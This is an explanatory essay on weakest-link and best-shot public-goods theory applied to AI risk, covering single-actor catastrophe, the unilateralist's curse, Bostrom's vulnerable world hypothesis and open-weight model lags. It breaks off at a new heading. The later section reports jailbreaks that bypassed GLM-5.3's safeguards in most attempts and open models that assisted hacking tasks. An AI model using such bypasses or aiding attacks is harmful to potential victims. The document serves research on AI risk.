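# Single-Actor AI Harms and All-Party AI Coordination Benefits: Weakest-Link and Unanimity Structures

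## How separate contributions combine into a public good

A single-actor harm is a harm to everyone that any one capable actor can cause without help or consent. A unanimity benefit is one that appears only when every party it depends on takes part. One company, state or small group with a powerful enough AI system might cause a catastrophe however careful everyone else is. An AI system that helps rival states verify an arms agreement may be worth little to any of them until the last important rival accepts it. Containing a harm that one actor can cause may therefore require every important rival to cooperate. Economists can analyze both situations with the theory of public goods, which describes how the amount everyone receives depends on what each person contributes.

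### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the idea of non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson (1954) and that of excludability to Richard Musgrave (1959). National defence has both properties, because an army that protects Sally protects her neighbour Bob just as well, and Sally could not stop it from doing so. A grain of rice has neither. A film in a cinema is non-rival, but the owner can turn people away at the door, so economists class it as a club good. The definition does not depend on whether a government or a firm supplies the good. New technology can make a good excludable. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital technology has since given broadcasters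 ways to shut listeners out.

Nobody can exclude people who don't pay from a public good, so each person has a reason not to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out the argument: if the others produce the good, I will have it without contributing, and if they don't, my contribution will not be enough to produce it. Either way, I do better by keeping my money. When many people reason like this, they produce too little of the good or none, and everyone may end up worse off than if all had paid. Those who enjoy the good and leave the cost to others are called free riders. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the same incentive among AI developers. A company pays the whole cost of its own safety measures but captures only part of their benefit,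 so the market may supply too little safety.

David Hume described the problem in 1739–40 with a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours who own it together can agree to do the work, because each sees that if he fails in his part the consequence is "the abandoning the whole project". A thousand owners will not manage it, since each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Hume attributed the difference to numbers, but his two cases also differ in whether each owner's contribution is necessary. Either of the two neighbours can stop the work by withdrawing, whereas the work can go on without any particular one of the thousand, which makes the excuse tempting. A thousand owners would not have this excuse if each were responsible for an indispensable stretch of the drain.

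### Three aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the function that turns individual contributions into the total amount of a public good. (Economists also say "social composition function" or "aggregation technology".) The standard theory used a simple sum. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended it to two other rules, as Arce and Sandler recount in *Transnational public goods* (2001). Write xᵢ for the contribution of person i, n for the number of people, and X for the amount of the good that all of them receive. Then the rules are:

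- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If three people contribute 4, 7 and 10 units, the level of the public good is 21 under summation, 4 under weakest-link and 10 under best-shot. Under summation, one more unit from anyone raises the level by one. Under weakest-link, only the person contributing 4 can raise it, and under best-shot, only the person contributing 10 can raise it with a single extra unit.

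Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with a low-lying round island he named Anarchia, where the sea threatens to rise. Each inhabitant builds the stretch of dike along their own shore. Once the water passes the lowest stretch, it floods the whole island, so that stretch sets everyone's protection and any extra height elsewhere is wasted. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city wall to illustrate all three rules. The rule is summation if the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined labour. It is weakest-link if the wall's height varies and the enemy comes over at the lowest point. It is best-shot if the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

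### One example under all three rules

Suppose three players can each contribute one unit or nothing. Contributing a unit reduces the contributor's payoff by 2, and full provision of the good adds 3 to every player's payoff. Under the summation rule, each unit adds 1 to every player's payoff, so full provision takes all three units. Under the weakest-link rule, the good is provided in full if all three players contribute and not at all otherwise. Under the best-shot rule, one contribution is enough to provide it in full.

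The players choose at the same time and cannot bind one another. Their likely choices depend on the game's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The table gives each player's net gain, with the contributor's figure before the slash and the non-contributor's after it.

| Players who contribute | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
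|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| One | −1 / 1 | −2 / 0 | 1 / 3 |
| Two | 0 / 2 | −2 / 0 | 1 / 3 |
| All three | 1 / – | 1 / – | 1 / – |

Under summation, a player who contributes gives up 2 and gets back 1 from that unit, a loss of 1 whatever the others do. So nobody contributes and everyone gets 0, although each of the three would have gained 1 if all had contributed. This is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic free rider problem. Promises do not help much, because a player who is sure the other two will contribute still does better by not contributing (2 instead of 1).

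That temptation disappears under the weakest-link rule. If the other two contribute, the third player gains 1 by joining them and 0 by staying out, so "all contribute" is an equilibrium. But "none contribute" is also an equilibrium, since a lone contributor loses 2. All the players prefer the first equilibrium, but each needs assurance that the others will contribute. Contributing is worth the risk only if the chance that both others contribute is above two thirds. If they decide independently, each must be about 82% likely to contribute. With ten players and the same payoffs, each of the other nine would have to be about 96% likely to contribute.

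Best-shot creates a third kind of difficulty. A player gains 1 by being the only contributor, but a second contribution adds nothing. The game therefore has three equilibria in which nobody chooses at random, and in each of them one player contributes and nets 1 while the other two get 3. The total gain is 7, against 3 when all contribute under the other two rules. However, the players are identical, so nothing marks one of them out as the one who should contribute. Arce and Sandler, borrowing a phrase from Brian Skyrms, call this the curse of symmetry. In the equilibrium where each player chooses at random, each contributes about 18% of the time, and nobody contributes 54% of the time.

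The players face free riding under summation, a need for mutual assurance under weakest-link, and the question of who will contribute under best-shot. A solution to one of these problems can be useless for another. Suppose the players move one after another and each can see what the earlier ones did. Under summation this doesn't help, because each player still loses 1 for every unit contributed. Under weakest-link it solves the problem, because the last player will add the third contribution after seeing two, and the earlier players can work this out and contribute too. Varian proves a similar result for two players who can choose any level of effort. When they move in turn, only the best of the weakest-link equilibria remains. Under best-shot, the first two players hold back and the last one contributes.

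### When the players differ

Weakest-link problems are harder when the players are not identical. Suppose one islander on Anarchia would never want to build higher than two metres, whatever the neighbours did, and another would happily go to three. Matching walls of any height from zero to two metres are an equilibrium. At two metres the less anxious islander stops, and the other has no reason to build on alone. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the 1983 article, puts the equilibrium at two metres. Between two and three metres, one islander can gain only at the other's expense, but the efficient height, which is best for the two together, lies somewhere in that range, so even the best outcome they reach on their own is too low.

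Varian gets the same result for the reliability of a system that two people maintain. Under weakest-link, the person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost determines the system's reliability. Under summation, the person with the higher ratio determines it, and the other free rides. Varian then supposes that everyone values the system equally but that costs differ from person to person. Under weakest-link, efficient effort depends on the average cost, while actual effort depends on the highest cost in the group. Adding people tends to lower the group's lowest cost and raise its highest, so as a group grows, the system tends to become more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest-link.

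Differences of this kind would matter less if the party that wants more protection could buy it separately. Michael Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that this is possible on Anarchia, because an islander can build a dike around all of his or her own land, including the inland boundary. Brooks takes a square island that two people share equally. Each has a shoreline two sides long, so walling off one half takes three sides of dike, and the neighbour's decision to build or not then affects nobody else's safety. Protecting both halves separately takes five sides of dike, since the second islander gets the inland wall for free, while a joint dike takes four. This is a good objection to the island as an example, though it doesn't affect the formula X = min xᵢ. It also suggests testing any supposed weakest-link good by asking whether a party that distrusts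 its neighbours can protect itself at a bearable cost. If it can, the neighbours' neglect makes safety more expensive but not impossible.

### Thresholds and intermediate rules

Many goods fit none of the three formulas exactly. A threshold good appears only when contributions, or the number of contributors, reach a set level. When each person can only contribute or not, a threshold of one contributor is the best-shot rule, a threshold of everybody is the weakest-link rule, and thresholds in between combine the difficulties of both. If the three players in the example need two contributors, any pair can provide the good. Each of the two nets 1, and neither can drop out without losing the good, while the third player free-rides and gets 3. But "none contribute" is also an equilibrium, because a single contribution produces nothing. The players therefore need assurance that others will contribute,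 and they also have to settle which two will do so.

The incentive to contribute depends on what happens when contributions fall short. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If both pay, they split the cost and gain 25 each. If only one pays, that person covers the full 150 and loses 50, while the other gets 100 for nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither pays. If each can instead contribute at most 75, the station requires both contributions, so neither can free ride and the same threshold good becomes an assurance problem.

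Other intermediate rules soften the extremes. The diagram that Hirshleifer corrected in 1985 had been drawn as if a neighbour's extra height still counted for something, which is wrong for a pure weakest-link good. Hirshleifer pointed out that the faulty diagram came closer to fitting a family of cases between weakest-link and summation. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

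X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

When every contribution has a weight of 1, the public good is the sum of the contributions, which is the summation case. The weakest-link case gives the smallest contribution a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Weights can also fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, for example, contributions of 4, 7 and 10 give a total of 4 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 10. Every contributor's effort then counts, but each unit from the smallest contributor counts most.

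Economists call such goods "weaker-link". With a "better-shot" good, by contrast, the largest contribution has the greatest effect at the margin, the second largest the next greatest, and so on. Arce and Sandler argue that these milder forms are more common in international affairs than the extremes. They class pest control and protection against computer viruses as weaker-link. They class vaccine development as better-shot because the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines both did good, even though one had to be second best.

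Arce and Sandler also show that small changes in payoffs can greatly change the outcome. Two players may each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units of a weaker-link good at a cost of 2 per unit. In one version, the good is worth 2 to each player if only one player gives a single unit, 4 if both give one, 6 if one gives two and the other gives one, and 8 if both give two. This game has seven equilibria, including the best outcome, in which both players give two units and each nets 4. The other version differs mainly in that early units are worth more and later ones add less, so a single unit from one player is worth 3 to each and three units are worth 6.5. The best outcome is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player who cuts back from two units to one nets 4.5 instead of 4. Only two equilibria remain, and in both, one player gives a single unit and the other gives nothing. A good may therefore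 depend most on its smallest contributor and still suffer from ordinary free riding.

Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, treat the whole range with one formula. In its simplest form it is

X = (x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The formula gives summation when p is 1, approaches weakest-link as p falls towards minus infinity, and approaches best-shot as p rises towards plus infinity. Cornes and Hartley prove that if people can contribute any amount they can afford, then under standard assumptions about tastes a weaker-link good has exactly one equilibrium, while a better-shot good typically has several. A pure weakest-link good has a continuous range of equilibria, each better for everyone than those with lower contributions.

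Cornes and Hartley give a reason to doubt that sensible people would settle on the top of that range, though Varian calls it natural to think they would. As the formula gets closer to pure weakest-link, the single weaker-link equilibrium typically approaches a point that is not the best one. They add that laboratory evidence has given the optimistic view only qualified support.

### How the rules apply to AI safety

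Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's three rules to AI safety and conclude that different parts of the field follow different rules. Their "aggregate efforts" category, which is their name for summation, covers the joint development of standards for assessing safety. Their "weakest link" category covers basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger people everywhere. They compare this to disease surveillance. Their "single best-shot" category covers technical breakthroughs, such as advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) or in methods that make systems robust. Others can use such an advance once one group has made it, so Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on the key problems and making sure the solutions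 reach everyone.

The best-shot entry fits its rule well, but the entry for standards is less secure. Blomquist and colleagues compare standards to the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, which they say needed comprehensive participation, and they warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. Under true summation, the group loses only the missing participant's share. If developers can move to the one country without standards, the group loses much more than that country's share, and the rule is closer to weakest-link.

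Blomquist and colleagues sort safety measures by the kind of effort they need, but they do not separate preventing harm from the benefits of coordination, and a single measure can serve both. Monitoring, for example, may catch dangerous development in the country being monitored, and it may also give rival governments enough confidence in one another to sign an agreement. If one government refuses monitoring, dangerous work can go on there unseen, and that gap may be all that matters for preventing harm. Coordination can still benefit the governments that accept monitoring, since they can check on each other and may still find an agreement among themselves worth having.

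## Harms that a single actor can cause

One unmonitored country can matter so much because a single-actor harm depends on the most dangerous thing that anyone does. Rate each actor's most dangerous action on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and write dᵢ for actor i's rating. If the worst action determines the harm that everyone suffers, then

D = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

Now define each actor's care as cᵢ = 10 − dᵢ and everyone's safety as S = 10 − D. The actor with the highest danger is the one with the least care, so

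S = 10 − max(d₁, …, dₙ) = min(c₁, …, cₙ)

Three laboratories have danger levels of 2, 3 and 9 and care levels of 8, 7 and 1, where care is ten minus danger. The harm is 9, the highest danger level, and the safety is 1, the lowest care level. In Hirshleifer's terms, harm follows the best-shot rule and safety follows the weakest-link rule, but both rules describe the same structure here. This equivalence assumes that the others cannot shield themselves, whereas Brooks's islanders could do so with an inland wall.

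### Mutual restraint

Many goods of this kind require everyone to refrain from doing something. The economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* puts them in a separate category, mutual restraint. Barrett's table of global public goods, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, lists the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear testing and biotechnology research in this category, and disease eradication under "weakest link". Rich countries may have to pay for eradication in poor ones. Mutual restraint needs no such financing, but it is hard to enforce because a country that holds back gives up whatever it would have gained by acting.

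Some of these goods do not follow the minimum rule. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but non-proliferation still benefits everyone because a tenth nuclear-armed state would add to the danger. The rule fits better where one breach causes most of the harm, as the release of a deadly pathogen would.

People must also agree that the act is harmful. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) accepts most of Barrett's scheme but objects to applying it to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Anomaly argues that the public goods framework is appealing because everyone can recognize certain outcomes as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and that many people do not see these bans as beneficial. An actor who breaks a disputed ban may believe that the act does good.

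### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Usually an actor does not cause a catastrophe for certain but has some chance of causing one. Write pᵢ for actor i's chance in a given year. The world gets through the year only if every actor does. If the risks are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

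If each actor independently has a 2% chance of causing the harm in a given year, the chance that at least one of five actors causes it that year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With fifty actors, the chance is 64%. It is also 64% for five actors over ten years, if the years are independent too.

When the risks are equal, no single actor is the weakest link. If one of the fifty eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only from 63.6% to 62.8%, while if all fifty halved their risks, it would fall to 39%. When one actor is much more reckless than the rest, the total depends mostly on that actor. Suppose one of five has a risk of 20% and the others have 2% each, for a total of 26%. If the four careful actors eliminated their risks, the total would still be 20%. If the reckless actor instead reduced its risk to 2%, the total would be 9.6%.

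Correlation between failures can matter as much as the number of actors. For given individual risks, the total risk is lowest when a single cause would make every actor fail together. Five actors with a 2% risk each then have a total risk of 2%. More generally, P equals the largest pᵢ in this case, which is the maximum rule. The total risk is highest when at most one of the catastrophes can happen, because the individual risks then add up, to 10% for the five actors.

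Many real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed, and that each actor who uses it then has a 20% chance of setting off the disaster. Each actor's risk is still 2%. Five actors now have a joint risk of 6.7%, and fifty have about 10%, because a safe technology causes no disaster however many actors use it. Treating the risks as independent would therefore overestimate the danger from large numbers of actors. Dependence can also increase the danger, as when one actor's haste leads the others to take more risk and so raises their pᵢ.

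How large each pᵢ is, and what could lower it, depends on why an actor would cause the harm. The actor may want the harm itself, may gain from an act that risks it, or may mistake a harmful act for a good one.

### Malice

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and no non-state group is believed to have had one. If bombs were as easy to make as Bostrom imagines, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could do it. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and whom threats of punishment therefore would not stop. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million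 belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

The more damage an act does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

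Reducing the number of malicious people helps less than one might expect. If independent attackers are expected to carry out ten attacks a year, halving their number still leaves a 99.3% chance of at least one attack that year. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The number of attackers it would take to destroy civilization with a future technology is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers changes it by less than a third of one order of magnitude, so it would prevent collapse only in a narrow range of cases. Screening is more useful while a technology is new and only a few specialized laboratories can use it.

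### Private gain

Far more actors would risk a catastrophe for profit or power than would cause one on purpose. The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models competitors who fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win, and who run a large risk of one anyway. Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict a technology, and xᵢ stands for player i's looseness. Somewhere there is a critical level that nobody knows in advance. If the loosest player reaches it, everyone gets a payoff of −1. Otherwise the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

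xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

The winner gets π and the losers get 0. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. When α is close to zero, all players have nearly the same chance of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest player is almost sure to win.

A player who is stricter than the loosest rival can relax to that rival's level and win more often without adding any risk of catastrophe, because the rival already determines that risk. So in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all the players are equally loose. Whether they stay at a given level depends on the player who values winning most, since that player has the strongest reason to loosen further. The least anxious islander on Anarchia had a similar influence over the dike, but the islanders were not also competing for a prize.

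Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to looseness. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

Suppose the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe (π = 0.1) and a small lead is very decisive (α = 30). Two players then run a 42% risk of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, each wins half the time, as they would have if both had kept their technology safe, so the extra risk gains them nothing. With α = 3, the risk is 7%. Polborn also proves that if α is large enough, in the only equilibrium everyone drops all restraint, however little they value the prize.

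Additional competitors make the players more careful. With π = 0.1 and α = 30, the risk falls to 32% with five players and 21% with ten. When there are many rivals, slightly loosening safety is less likely to determine who wins, while a catastrophe harms each player as much as before. The risk is highest with two players, and a single developer, with nobody to beat, would choose a safer level than any of these groups.

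This result differs from the formula in which every additional actor adds risk because the two rest on different assumptions. Polborn's players all face the same unknown threshold, so a newcomer who matches the others adds no new way for things to go wrong. If each developer's system could fail in its own way, the newcomer would add a separate risk, which could outweigh the gain in caution. The model therefore gives little reason to welcome more developers unless their risks have a common source.

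Other models support the link between decisiveness and danger. The draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) extends a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which the team with the best performance always wins, safety work lowers performance, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In that earlier model, when teams are hostile enough to one another, the risk rises as they learn more about each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues let luck affect who wins. They find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most conditions, and that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is often safer, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less.

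Emery and colleagues also model a case in which the loser's system can cause harm. Overall safety is then a weighted sum of both sides' safety work, and the risk grows as the loser's weight increases. Losers tend to be the less capable developers, who cut more corners. Each side can also free-ride on the other's caution, which is not possible with a pure weakest-link good such as the dike.

How much a company gains by winning a real AI race is an empirical question. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, but they also note that being first is not always an advantage. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation. If being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to neglect safety. Askell and colleagues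 therefore present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

### Honest error

An actor who wants only the common good can also cause such harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the group acts too often even if nobody is selfish or biased. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

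Suppose an action is truly worth −1, and each actor's estimate contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor's estimate is positive only if the error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five independent actors each go ahead when their estimate is positive, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With twenty actors, it is 97%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it.

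The size of the effect depends on how the group decides. The table gives the chance that five actors with these errors take a harmful action, and the chance that they take a beneficial one of equal size.

| Who decides | Action worth −1 | Action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who sees a positive value | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One actor chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
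| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |

Averaging does best because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The highest estimate, by contrast, gets further from the truth as the group grows.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting. They can do so by sharing what they know, voting or deferring to existing institutions. American microbiologists took this approach in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines the following year. People cannot always share what they know, because the dangerous act may be releasing that information.

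Actors who cannot communicate can still demand stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the true values of possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four actors is for each to go ahead only if it estimates the action's value to be above 1. This reduces the chance that someone takes a harmful action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, and a beneficial action worth +1 still goes ahead about 94% of the time. All these remedies need everyone to follow them. If four of the five actors defer to the group and the fifth does not, the harmful action still has a 16% chance of going ahead.

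The calculation assumes that the actors' errors are independent. This favors the argument, because people who read the same studies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one of the five acting falls from 58% to about 41%. If all five make identical errors, it falls to 16%.

Another objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case and quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who themselves doubt that universal conformity would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. Acting alone turned out badly for Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Bostrom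 and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards action. The historical record is also a poor guide to catastrophes, since it contains only mistakes that civilization survived. The record is a good reason not to apply the principle of conformity to every leak or invention, but a much weaker reason to ignore it where an error would be irreversible.

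### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

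The paper distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1: destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, as with easy nukes.
- Type 2a: a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is a world in which whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation. A race to build superintelligent AI could be another.
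- Type 2b: a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type 0: a technology carries a hidden risk, and its developers cause the disaster by accident.

Type 2b follows the summation rule and is not a single-actor harm, because no one participant matters much. The other types can all involve a single actor. Type 0 differs from the unilateralist's curse in that the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated well. Physicists made a shared error of this sort in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, and a vote among them would not have corrected it. They expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

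Bostrom argues that halting all technological development would be unrealistic and would sacrifice enormous benefits, but that governments and researchers can slow especially dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones. He argues that protecting the world against the whole range of vulnerabilities would require both preventive policing reliable enough to stop nearly every individual attempt and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Policing alone does not solve Type 2a, because a government that fully controls its own citizens can still start a war. An extreme version of policing would have everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI systems check the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

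Bostrom lists many of the serious objections to this. Such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority punish unusual opinions or ways of life. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. Even an unused surveillance system is dangerous, because a later government could switch it on. In the probability formula, the system lowers the risk from many actors but adds a powerful new actor with its own risk.

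Bostrom answers that waiting is also risky. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, and a system built in calm times that requires several independent parties to approve its use may be safer than one a government builds in a panic. This is a reason to prepare, but it does not show that the safeguards would hold, and Bostrom leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. More limited measures, such as closer monitoring of DNA synthesis and background checks in certain laboratories, restrict freedom far less but protect against fewer threats.

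Preventive policing is itself vulnerable to the weakest-link problem it is meant to overcome. A single country could defeat it by refusing to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy. Bostrom notes that unanimous consent is not strictly necessary, because one dominant superpower could impose the system on the rest. Everyone's safety would then depend on how that superpower behaved.

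## When the single-actor assumption holds for AI

Measures as drastic as Bostrom's make sense only if one actor could cause a catastrophe with AI. That claim assumes that one actor can gain the dangerous capability, that others cannot block its effects, and that nobody can undo the damage. All three assumptions are plausible for an engineered pathogen. They are weaker for most cyberattacks, and some of the most serious AI harms do not fit them at all.

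### Reaching the capability

People use a closed AI model through the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can download, change and run the model. The strongest models are closed. In Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), closed models take the top four places on an index of general ability on 1 September, and open-weight models take the next four. The time an open-weight model takes to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long a capability stays with a few companies.

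*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an average is more informative than the figure for any one date. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months for January to May 2026.

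The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag of the previous version, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

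The true lag may be longer. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers have had less chance to train on. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Even the longest of these estimates is under a year.

Few actors can train a frontier model, because training takes an enormous number of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably holds. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000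 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity, and would still have about eight times as much if the Chinese site were at the top of the interval. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

A single site is a poor guide to a country's total capacity, though. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap, although these totals include data centres of every kind. Kimi K3.1 Pro also came within about two months of the best public models despite China's shortage of chips. The cost of computing power keeps the number of frontier developers small, but other developers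 have stayed close behind them.

Running a finished model is far cheaper than training one. AISI tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. According to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

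Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse harmful requests, but users can easily bypass this training. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. In its tests, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses.

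Access to a capability follows the best-shot rule. If nine developers keep it closed and a tenth publishes the weights, everyone has it, and nobody can recall the copies. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Its successor was strong enough that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues were warning that anyone could download a model that builds complete attacks by itself.

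A person with such a model is still far from able to cause a catastrophe. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of the 32, on a network with no active defenders. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI removes such bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what once took a team of experts. The evidence is much better for hacking, where a program can immediately check whether an attack worked, than for laboratory work.

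So the first premise already holds for a few frontier developers, and within months it also holds for many other people whose main obstacle was lacking a capable model. The probability of at least one catastrophe then depends on a much larger number of actors.

### Blocking the effects

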